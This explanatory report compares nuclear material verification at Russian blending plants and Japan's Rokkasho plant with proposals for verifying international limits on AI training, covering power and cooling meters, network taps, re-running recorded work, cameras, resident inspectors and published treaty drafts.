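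The drafters wanted to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties, according to *HEU Transparency Program*, an account of the American office in Russia. The two governments called their inspectors "monitors" and settled most of the details in technical annexes for each plant.

### The offices at Novouralsk and Portsmouth

The US Department of Energy opened a permanent office at the Novouralsk plant in August 1996. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, says that two to four monitors usually staffed the office in two-month rotations and could enter the plant every day. The monitors put seals on containers and some equipment, and obtained the Russian records of how much uranium the plant was blending.

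Monitors could also ask at random, up to four times a year, for samples from the pipes where the uranium was blended. Russian technicians took and analysed the samples while the Americans watched. By October 1998 they had taken 11, which cost the United States about $11,300 each, and the results showed that the plant was blending weapons-grade uranium. This was good evidence that the plant was not substituting ordinary uranium on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it was not doing so occasionally. If the plant had used ordinary uranium 10% of the time, 11 random samples would have had a 69% chance of detecting it.

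Argonne National Laboratory's *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* says that monitors staffed the office almost 80% of the time, which left it empty for more than 70 days a year. The plant's managers would have known when the Americans were away, so seals and records had to cover those periods.

Russia had similar rights in the United States, because it wanted assurance that nobody would enrich the fuel again for American weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Implementing HEU Transparency Measures* describes a permanent Russian office at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio, where the fuel arrived. Russian monitors could also visit the factories that turned the fuel into fuel assemblies, but not the reactors. In May 2001 the work at Portsmouth moved to a plant in Paducah, Kentucky.

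Russian monitors probably didn't live at Portsmouth all year. GAO counts seven Russian visits to American plants from 1996 to 1998. Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, describe a two-week trip in October 2005 as the fifth, so they may have counted visits differently from GAO. On either count, the Russians came far less often than the Americans went to Russia. They also had less to fear, because the United States no longer needed new weapons uranium.

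### Six visits a year at the other plants

The Americans could visit each of the other three plants up to six times a year for up to five days each time, so monitors could be present for at most 30 days a year. They had to give 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. A plant that wanted to substitute other uranium could have done it between visits.

From 1997, monitors had portable detectors to check the uranium on these visits. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and the rate at which they reach the detector shows the enrichment. The method worked on sealed containers, which mattered because the shapes of the weapon parts inside were secret. Monitors later measured the shavings to see whether their enrichment matched that of the parts. The Americans were not certified to work in Russian plants, so Russian technicians operated the detectors under their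 supervision. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the program took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year.

Monitors could not watch the weapon parts being cut into shavings after they left the sealed container. The Department of Energy suggested that the Russians cover the parts with a shroud during cutting, so that monitors could be in the room without seeing the design. The plant at Ozersk was interested, but by the 1999 audit the Russian ministry in charge had not approved the idea.

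### What the auditors could not confirm

The most basic gap in the early years was that about a third of the fuel delivered from 1995 to 1998, or 496 of 1,487 tonnes, came from plants where monitoring had not yet started. This fuel represented about 17 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for roughly 680 warheads at the Department of Energy's rate of 25 kg each. GAO reports that the US government accepted the gap deliberately because it wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly and Russia needed the money.

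Later inspections could not fully close this gap, because the fuel from those shipments was already in the United States and its enrichment would not prove where it came from. The Americans may still have been right not to wait for perfect access, since waiting would have left more weapons uranium in Russian stores when theft was a serious concern.

Monitors also had no access to the sites where Russia dismantled its warheads. Russia had a large stock of HEU outside weapons, so it could have supplied uranium from storage and left the warheads intact. This mattered if the aim was to reduce the number of warheads, but much less if it was to reduce the amount of bomb material, since any HEU that was blended down could no longer be used in a bomb.

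Even at the plants they could enter, the Americans could not follow the uranium through the whole process. Officials told the auditors they were confident that the plants were blending weapons-grade uranium, but they would not be highly confident that all the fuel came from it until instruments were recording continuously at all three blending plants.

In 1997 monitors did find one discrepancy, a cylinder of fuel shipped to the United States that did not meet the agreement's requirements. The State Department refused to accept it as part of the deal, and the American company that handled the purchases paid for it in 1999 under a separate commercial contract. Because the agreement was a sale, the buyer could easily reject one cylinder without accusing Russia of abandoning the whole deal.

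### Instruments on the blending pipes

The instruments that the auditors were waiting for measured the gas in three pipes. One carried the weapons uranium, another the 1.5% uranium and the third the blended product. The quantities of uranium-235 had to balance:

HEU flow × 90% + diluting flow × 1.5% = product flow × product enrichment.

For example, each kilogram of weapons uranium needs 28.5 kg of the weaker uranium to make 29.5 kg of fuel at 4.5%.

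The instruments measured enrichment by counting gamma rays, as the portable detectors did, and corrected for the density of the gas. To measure flow, they used a small neutron source to split some of the uranium-235 atoms passing through the pipe. A shutter in front of the source opened and closed at ten-second intervals, so the fragments moved down the pipe in bursts. Detectors further along picked up each burst, and the delay showed how fast the gas was moving.

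The same shutter helped show whether the weapons uranium reached the product pipe. On the weapons-uranium pipe, it also stayed shut for every second ten-minute interval. Benton and colleagues explain that if gas from that pipe was entering the product pipe, detectors there would register the same ten-minute pattern. A plant could not produce this signal just by running weapons uranium through one pipe and making fuel from something else in another.

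The specification allowed the flow measurements an error of 20% either way, or six tonnes on 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year. The instruments could show that blending was under way, but the Americans still needed the plants' records and the weights of the delivered cylinders to establish the exact quantities. The instruments also could not show whether the uranium had come from a weapon.

Russia accepted the instruments in October 1996, as part of a package of stronger measures, in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. Installation at Novouralsk took until early 1999. Russian authorities had to license the equipment, and officials worried about what the United States would do with the data. The Americans planned to equip Zelenogorsk by September 1999 but did so only in 2003. Seversk followed in October 2004, eight years after Russia had accepted the instruments. By then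 Russia had probably blended more than 200 of the 500 tonnes. As with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the two sides had agreed on the equipment before settling how to use it.

### Rokkasho: too much plutonium to measure precisely

At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, inspectors have to detect a small loss of plutonium from a very large flow. A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium. Rokkasho's design capacity is 800 tonnes of fuel a year. If about 1% of that is plutonium, the plant would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or about 1,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

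Inspectors check such a plant by drawing up a balance for a given period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Measurement errors keep the result from being exactly zero, and some plutonium isn't measured at all. Some fuel sticks to the chopped metal tubes or settles as undissolved particles. At an earlier German plant, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the plutonium in those particles went unmeasured. More plutonium is in pipes, pumps and columns, where nobody can measure it directly.

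For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error. If the standard error is 1% of the material processed, the top of Cochran's range for the usual discrepancy, that loss is about 3.3% of the material processed.

| Period covered by the balance | Plutonium processed | Standard error | Smallest loss detected with 95% probability |
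|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Ten days | 219 kg | 2.2 kg | 7.2 kg |

On a yearly balance, the host could take more than 30 significant quantities before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. Shorter periods make a sudden theft much easier to detect. The table's figures are optimistic because they leave out the error in measuring what is still in the tanks at the end of each period, which doesn't shrink when the period does. Frequent balances also do little to detect slow theft, such as removing about 220 g every ten days to take 8 kg in a year.

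Ehinger and Johnson (2009) write in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that the IAEA always knew measurements alone could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material at Rokkasho. Inspectors planned to verify the material in process about every ten days instead of once a month, because the plant's sampling system could not draw from enough tanks at once for a full monthly check. To make up for the limits of measurement, the IAEA also collected evidence that the plant was operating as its owner declared.

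### Checking the plant before anyone sealed it

Inspectors can only trust a tank reading if they know the tank's shape and which pipes lead to it. At a reprocessing plant they must learn this before fuel arrives, because afterward much of the equipment is in rooms too radioactive to enter. Operators used to send the IAEA their design information only six months before opening. By then the plant was built, and any new instrument had to fit around the existing pipes. At Japan's older plant at Tokai, the IAEA concluded that adding an acceptable automatic sampling system would be too intrusive and expensive.

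The IAEA began working on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started. From 1988 to 1992, a forum of more than 50 experts, funded largely by Japan, worked out how to inspect such a large plant. Its recommendations included early design checks, unattended instruments and an on-site laboratory.

Inspectors could not check everything, so they set priorities. They judged a little under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels to be relevant to safeguards. The operator calibrates a vessel by adding known amounts of liquid and recording the instrument readings. Inspectors used the operator's data for the less important vessels, watched at least one calibration run for more important ones, and fully inspected three runs for the most important. They also traced critical pipes and rechecked a random selection of rooms just before workers permanently closed those rooms. A laser scanner recorded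 the positions of pipes and equipment in three dimensions so that later scans could reveal changes.

This work uncovered a serious flaw in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel accurately. Operators can find the depth of liquid in such a tank by blowing air through a submerged tube and measuring the pressure. At Rokkasho, air bubbles collected under the sheaths that held the tubes steady and made the readings wrong, even though the Japanese had built a full copy of the tank beforehand. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. If nobody had noticed the flaw until the plant was radioactive, the repair would have been much harder and every plutonium balance would have started from a wrong measurement.

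Even with early access, contracts with the builders made the design hard to change, and the IAEA could not yet say exactly what it needed. Ehinger and Johnson still consider early involvement the project's most important lesson.

### Cameras, detectors and a laboratory on site

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. The fuel storage ponds have 12 cameras above the water and six below the surface. Radiation detectors register each fuel assembly and which way it is moving. Halbig, Ianakiev and colleagues, who worked on this system at Los Alamos, expected up to 1,000 assemblies to arrive in 90 days at the busiest times. Pairing the detectors with the video made it easier for inspectors to review so much data.

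Other instruments track the fuel after workers have chopped it. Some measure neutrons from curium, an element present in spent fuel, to estimate how much plutonium is left in the waste. Inspectors can also compare readings from neighbouring tanks, since liquid that leaves one should appear in the next. A host would have to falsify several records consistently to hide a transfer.

Some checks require chemical analysis. Sending samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna takes time, and the plutonium has to travel in small, dried samples. Since 2005 the IAEA and Japan have operated a laboratory at the plant, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The Japanese safeguards centre NMCC says each side analyses samples independently. The samples come from the operator's own sampling system, so the IAEA added equipment that tracks each vial and confirms which tank it came from.

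Sharing equipment was less economical than the experts had hoped. The IAEA had to ensure that neither the operator nor the Japanese government could alter the data, but most systems had few protections when installed. The operator also could not normally see the IAEA's results before submitting its own figures, because it could have adjusted its figures to match. Ehinger and Johnson recommend separate instruments for each party wherever there is room, but Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe plans for extensive shared instruments at the fuel plant under construction next to Rokkasho.

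### Who paid and who held the instruments

By September 1998 the US Department of Energy had spent about $44 million on monitoring in Russia, about 35% of it on visits and the Novouralsk office, and it planned to spend another $45 million over the next three years. These sums were small next to the $12 billion Russia expected from the sale. The $100 million advance shows that a customer can buy better access, but rival governments limiting their own AI training may not have that option.

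At Rokkasho, the IAEA, the Japanese government and the plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, shared the cost, and other member states helped develop equipment. Ehinger and Johnson think the operator should pay the largest share. Paying the most gives the operator a reason to plan for inspections early, when changes are cheapest, but also makes it more important for the inspectorate to control the finished instruments.

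American monitors in Russia could attach their own seals, but they relied on Russian staff to take samples and portable measurements. The IAEA had much more direct control at Rokkasho, with its own instruments and a laboratory where it could get independent results. It needed that control because it was trying to detect a loss of a few kilograms. The monitors in Russia mainly had to confirm that the plants were diluting weapons uranium at roughly the declared rate.

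### Did instruments replace people?

In Russia, the blending instruments replaced the random samples at Novouralsk but not the visits. The Arms Control Association describes a change from visiting inspectors to remote monitoring at the blending plants, but Benton and colleagues report 24 visits in 2005, after the instruments covered all the blending. They also report that ten people were assigned to the Novouralsk office that year. Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* also reports 24 visits a year near the end of the program. Monitors had other work to do because the instruments could not be used to check containers of weapon parts or the plants' accounts.

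Instruments might save inspection labour at reprocessing plants. When Tokai was running, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly inventory. That is at least three inspector-days per operating day, or 600 in a year with 200 operating days. For a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the IAEA's model agreement caps routine inspections at 30 × √8,000, or about 2,700 inspector-days a year.

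Rokkasho is remote, which gave the IAEA a strong reason to use unattended instruments instead of more inspectors. But someone still has to review the recordings and repair the equipment, and Ehinger and Johnson complain that reviewing the cameras takes too much time. They consider trained inspectors in the plant more valuable than any of its instruments.

### When the plants stood idle

Russia halted fuel deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). Part of its payment came as natural uranium, which it had trouble selling. The American office at Novouralsk seems to have stayed open during these halts. Between August 1996 and March 1999, 55 monitors served there, an average of more than three for each two-month rotation, so a long closure is unlikely. Keeping monitors at a plant during a stoppage costs money, but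 they can confirm that the plant has stopped and be present when it restarts.

Rokkasho has been idle for much longer. Construction began in 1993, and the plant has separated plutonium only in test runs, which started in 2006. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it also had to meet new safety standards, as World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant* explains. In August 2024, the owner postponed completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

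While no fuel is moving through the plant, the large measurement errors stop accumulating, and inspectors can rely mainly on seals, cameras and checks of the stored material. But they can't switch off the instruments, because spent fuel and separated plutonium remain on the site. The IAEA also has to replace ageing equipment. It has to train new staff too, because many of the inspectors who checked the pipes before workers sealed the rooms will have left by the time the plant opens.

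## Inspectors and instruments stationed in an AI data center

Inspectors at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant can't judge by eye how much plutonium is in a pipe, and a resident inspector in a data center similarly couldn't tell by looking at the racks whether the chips were training a model. Monitoring the computing would take instruments, which suggests that the inspectors' role would be to keep the host from tampering with them.

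*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes equipment that two rival governments could add to existing data centers. Neither government has to trust chips made by the other, but both need guards, cameras and inspections to know that nobody has rewired or replaced the equipment.

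### What a resident can see

A resident inspector can see if a rack is missing, a new cable connects two rooms, a seal is broken or someone has moved a sensor. Cankaya's design includes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the instruments' cables, and the people who enter the building and the devices they touch. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts at random. Checking every seal on 1,400 racks, at half a minute per rack, would take one resident nearly 12 hours, or about two working days alongside other duties.

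Resident inspectors should pay most attention to cables at the largest sites, where an agreement may have to rely on the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest on data flow between small groups of chips. The host would have to rewire such a site before a large run, and a resident could notice that work on the day it began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes adopting the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, which could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

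A resident inspector can easily confirm that a data center is switched off, because the fans stop and the electricity meter barely moves. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

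Inspectors can learn very little about what running servers are computing by walking through the hall, and the host can make its screens show anything.

### Power and cooling meters

A large training run makes a site's electricity use rise and fall about once a second, because the chips all compute together, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. When a site answers customers' requests, the requests arrive at different moments, so their peaks and dips largely cancel out. Lockwood quotes a finding in *training vs inference* that training can change power draw by up to 37.5% of capacity within two seconds, compared with 9% for answering requests.

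Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter on a site's incoming power supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they adapted a sonar method that follows a tone as its pitch changes. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes and gave a false alarm in 1% of checks on other work.

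A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that follows the rules would trigger about three false alarms a day. Inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's readings together. With daily judgments and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method caught at least 87% of runs, even with the best disguise the researchers found. Across 60 sites, that rate would still produce about 22 false alarms a year. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days.

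These results come from simulated data centers, and Kimpson and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a real facility, although technicians could clamp suitable meters onto supply cables now. In the standard simulation, the main run takes 90% of the power available for AI work, so a run on a tenth of the chips would probably be harder to detect. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger the alarm, as would a permitted training run. The method therefore suits sites that the host has declared to be only for serving customers.

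Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured real hardware instead, clamping a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and taking ten million readings a second. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28–69%. The best disguises escaped detection in 12–52% of recordings, but an additional test reduced this to 2% or less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues this work with recordings in which periods of training are hidden among declared customer requests.

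Inspectors would not fit such a probe to each of 100,000 chips, and if they fitted only a few hundred, the host could train on the others. A resident inspector could solve this by moving the probes to randomly chosen chips. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need continuous on-site monitoring.

Cooling meters guard against a power supply that bypasses the electricity meter, such as a hidden generator. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling water carries it away:

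heat = water flow × 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per °C × temperature rise.

A 100-megawatt site needs about 2.4 tonnes of cooling water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. If 2,000 undeclared Rubin chips drew five megawatts from a hidden supply, the heat carried away by the water would exceed the metered electricity by 5%. Good industrial meters could probably detect this within hours, but the water warms too slowly to reveal the repeating rises and falls in power use during training.

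### Cameras

Cameras can monitor a data center at times and in places that a resident inspector can't. Scher and Thiergart would point them at the chips to record anyone who removes, adds or modifies one. They expect inspectors to install their own cameras. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which inspectors check on site. Data centers already have security cameras, so this part of the system could start almost immediately.

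How soon tampering is discovered depends on how often someone reviews the footage. A resident inspector could review the previous night's footage every morning. If technicians collected it only once a month, a theft might go unnoticed for a month.

### Taps that record network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. In the later design, a splitter made of fused glass fibres diverts some of the light into a simple device, which computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to both the host and the inspectorate. The host stores the data and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the device has sent out nothing else. The inspectorate can later pick hashes at random and require the host to produce the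 matching data.

A network tap works continuously but can't recognise training by itself, so inspectors still have to examine the lasting evidence it provides. At a site that serves customers, Cankaya would put taps around groups of a few hundred chips, where a surge in traffic between groups might quickly reveal a training run. If the agreement permits large training runs, the taps have to go around the whole cluster or on the much faster links inside it.

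The host might also try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block this completely and would use filters and jamming to keep the rate below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, the host would need about 500 years to send out a two-terabyte model, but could still send about 125 characters of text a second.

As Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps don't require new AI chips, and engineers can add them to any data center. Stock exchanges already use them, and Deutsche Börse has 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt. But engineers were still testing whether they could split the light on the fastest links under realistic conditions, and nobody had yet built a suitably tamper-resistant version of the filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic.

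### Re-running recorded work

Inspectors would repeat some of the computation to find out what the recorded traffic represents. Cankaya's plan puts a secure room inside the host's data center. The room's only connections to outside networks are closely controlled links for the inspectorate's requests and the results. It contains three small clusters: one trusted by the host, one trusted by the inspectorate and one from a third party. The host supplies the data behind the chosen hashes, and each cluster repeats the computation. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it contains little more than whether the computation matched its description.

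Exact repetition requires recording details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that this need not slow the host's work and has demonstrated it with a model of four billion parameters. The demonstration software still has to become much faster.

If inspectors choose records in proportion to chip-hours, they can use the same formula as for sampling chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 13% of a month's computing at Abilene, so inspectors would need only 23 checks for a 95% chance of finding part of it, regardless of how the host had described the work.

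Instead of falsely describing a workload, the host could claim that the chips were idle, but a power meter would show that they were running. Inspectors could also fill the chips' memory with random data, leaving no room for a model, and then check that all the data is still there. This takes tens of minutes for a group of chips, or hours if inspectors also have to fill the servers' storage drives.

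Re-running can't reveal a violation until inspectors have drawn a sample of the work and repeated it. With daily samples, they might detect a prohibited run within a day or two, while monthly samples could come long after the run had ended.

Cryptographic proofs might one day replace the secure room. They let a host prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as the answer, and 94 times under heavy load. If inspectors asked for proof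 of one answer in 10,000, the host's GPU time would rise by less than 1%. FlashProve doesn't cover training, but if a host could show that nearly all its chip-hours went to customers, it would have little computing left for a prohibited training run.

### Prototypes in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes testing in the second half of 2026. Amodo was building a pilot that combined network taps and re-running on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. The paper is the developers' own account and reports no results.

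Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on what a first working version should include. They also found that the field was short of money and skilled people and that demonstrations were at a very early stage.

An inspectorate that began work in 2027 could therefore install cameras, seals, and power and heat meters immediately, but it couldn't yet rely on taps and re-running to show that a large site was complying.

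### How many people it takes

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because holidays, illness and training reduce a 40-hour work week to about 34 hours on average. The table compares three arrangements for 60 data centers. Each visit involves two technicians, who spend two days at the site and one day travelling.

| Arrangement | Staff per site | Staff for 60 sites | Hours a week with someone on site |
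|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock post for one person | 4.9 | 296 | 168 |
| Day-shift resident | 1.2 | 71 | 40 |
| Unattended instruments with monthly visits | 0.3 | 20 | about 4 |

The round-the-clock posts would need more inspectors than the IAEA had worldwide in 2021. The posts would need almost 600 inspectors if they worked in pairs so that nobody was alone with the equipment.

A day-shift resident who works from nine to five is away for 16 hours overnight and 64 hours over a weekend. Abilene could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in one night, or 70% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a weekend. The instruments would still record the computing, so the resident's absence matters mainly if an instrument fails or gives an alarm. Cankaya warns that a mismatch could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Someone has to examine the equipment before the host can alter it,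 so residents have to investigate as well as guard.

Two resident inspectors who live nearby and take turns on call could reach the site within about an hour, with less than half the staff of a round-the-clock post. Inspectors from abroad might need a day or more. A permanent post is easiest to justify at the largest sites, where the host has enough staff to rewire a hall overnight, and in the first years, before both sides trust the instruments.

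### Access that also exposes weaknesses

Some governments may refuse resident inspectors because they fear spying. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. An inspecting state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. A resident inspector might learn which transformer or pump would shut down the whole data center if it failed. Daley expects AI to sharpen this conflict, because better analysis of the same data reveals more about both violations and unrelated secrets.

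Instruments can also expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of a model, and even users' text. The inspectorate can limit the exposure by choosing the least detailed instrument that measures what it needs to know. A meter that takes two readings a second on the main supply reveals much less than a probe that takes ten million readings a second on one chip. Cankaya's taps release only hashes, and the sensors that detect hidden radio or sound signals send the inspectorate only an alarm.

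These measures protect data well, but they can't hide a building from people who work in it every day. The host can escort resident inspectors and restrict them to agreed routes, and it gets the same access to the rival's data centers in return. Commercial operators could probably accept that. A government is much less likely to accept foreign residents in halls that are also used for military work, so it would have to move that work elsewhere or settle for instruments and occasional visits.

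### Residents who grow close to the host

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The inspectors live nearby, work mainly in the daytime with some checks at night and on weekends, and can enter the plant at any hour. Inspectors who spend years at one site may become reluctant to accuse people they know, so the NRC has long limited each posting to seven years. Its inspectors also may not own shares in the companies they inspect.

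Resident inspectors can miss things even when they are rotated. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC had inspectors at the plant while the damage developed, but nobody can examine that spot while the reactor is running. Inspectors in a data center, however independent, have the same difficulty seeing the work inside the chips.

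The American monitors at Novouralsk stayed for only two months at a time, so they had little time to grow loyal to their hosts but also little time to learn what was normal at the plant. For a data center, postings of a year or two might be a reasonable compromise, with start dates staggered so that each newcomer works alongside someone who knows the site. The inspectorate could also send the instruments' readings to analysts who have never met the host's staff.

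### Pay and recruitment

Resident inspectors are cheap compared with the equipment they monitor. If each cost $400,000 a year, including housing and travel, a round-the-clock post staffed by about five inspectors would cost about $2 million a year. At a site with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is less than 0.1% of the chips' $3 billion value. Cankaya wants the added verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

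Finding suitable people is harder. AI companies can pay engineers far more than an inspectorate can, and a resident inspector who hopes to work for the host has a reason to be lenient. Requiring inspectors to wait before taking such a job would reduce this temptation but also put off some applicants. Cankaya found practically no community of treaty verification specialists in mainland China, so the Chinese side might have to train most of its inspectors from scratch.

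But most residents wouldn't need to be AI specialists. The American team at Votkinsk consisted mainly of a contractor's technicians, and technicians could also learn to check seals, trace cables and replace sensors in a data center. The few specialists could work from a central office and travel to a site when its instruments showed something the residents couldn't explain.

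## What published AI proposals say about visits and resident inspectors

Negotiators would have to settle five terms before inspectors could enter a data center: how often inspectors come, how much notice they give, whether any of them stay on site, how many visits they can make in a year, and what entitles them to an extra visit. Published proposals for AI agreements settle few of these terms. Most explain what inspectors or instruments should check but don't set a timetable.

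### Permanent access to every declared site

The most demanding terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). This draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until developers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

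The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover another run of that size. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule could cover a university's computer room as well as a site like Abilene.

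Periodic visits would be almost useless for enforcing the 10²⁴ limit at a large site. At 40% of peak performance, Abilene could complete a training run of that size in 55 minutes. A group of 16 H100s would need nearly five years. Seven such groups could do it in under nine months if the connections between them were fast enough.

Under *Article VII* of the draft, states accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared sites. The inspectorate can choose from methods that include in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms inside the chips, and repeating declared work at its own facility, so continuous verification doesn't necessarily require a person in every building. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first, and to make fewer inspections once tamper-resistant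 mechanisms in the chips can do more of the verification.

If the inspectorate decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance, the host has to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved instruments continually verify that they stay off. The host can therefore lose the use of its chips because of doubts about the instruments. If 100,000 chips worth $3 billion lose their value over four years, each month without power costs about $60 million. That gives the host a strong reason to help the instruments work, but it also makes any technical dispute much more serious than the one over a single railcar at Votkinsk.

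*Article VII* sets no number of visits, notice period or quota, and inspectors with permanent access would hardly need them. It lets the inspectorate treat sites differently depending on how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security, which would be necessary because the limit on site size is so low. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips were in clusters of 32, there would be about 6,300 sites. Keeping one person at each site around the clock would take about 31,000 people, more than 100 times the number of inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The draft would reduce the number of sites by moving existing chips into fewer places.

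### Visits as a substitute for missing technology

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten ways to detect violations. For data centers, it describes periodic inspections, inspectors who are present at all times, and short-notice challenge inspections. It cites New START's 18 inspections a year as a precedent but doesn't suggest a number for AI.

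They also point out that inspectors could probably detect prohibited runs only if the chips kept activity logs. Without logs, a visit can still establish how many chips a site has and their combined computing speed. Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip factories, where floor space and the number of machines for printing circuits limit how many chips a factory could have made. At AI companies, inspectors would review code and interview staff. The list includes a way to evade each method. For example, a host might falsify a data center's logs or finish a model in an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

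Scher and Thiergart treat visits as a substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so governments would have to give inspectors access until it does. At first, inspectors would have to count the chips in person. Later, servers around the world might confirm a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Inspectors would then not need to visit to confirm a chip's location, provided the host couldn't extract its secret key and reply from somewhere else. Their summary gives no interval between visits.

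*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts inspections near the end of a long sequence of steps. Each government would first regulate its own companies, using a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centers. They might also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. Challenges don't require a visit, so auditors could test hundreds of chips a day. But a challenge shows only whether a chip is in use, so it works well for checking a claim that chips are idle but poorly at a data center full of customers' work.

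National inspectors would come later, to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the usage reports matched what they found. An international agency would eventually monitor the national systems, and the last phase of Belfield's plan for the agency is trial inspections of data centers. He also proposes random audits of who holds advanced chips. States without a certified system couldn't import these chips, which is a strong incentive for most countries but a weaker one for those that can make their own. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and he doesn't specify how often inspections would happen or how much notice sites would get.

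### Designs that rely mainly on instruments

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, starts from four pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work.

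These assumptions favour instruments over people. If small sites matter, an inspectorate can't station residents at all of them, and if the work is secret, the host won't want residents there. Harack and colleagues propose fitting data centers with hardware used only for verification. A separate data center, checked by both sides, would run tests on the results without revealing the underlying secrets. The researchers think states couldn't verify rules on data center computing this way today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary gives no timetable for visits, and it lists the question of whether verification needs humans at all as a political choice still to be made. Someone would presumably still have to check that the hardware hadn't been moved.

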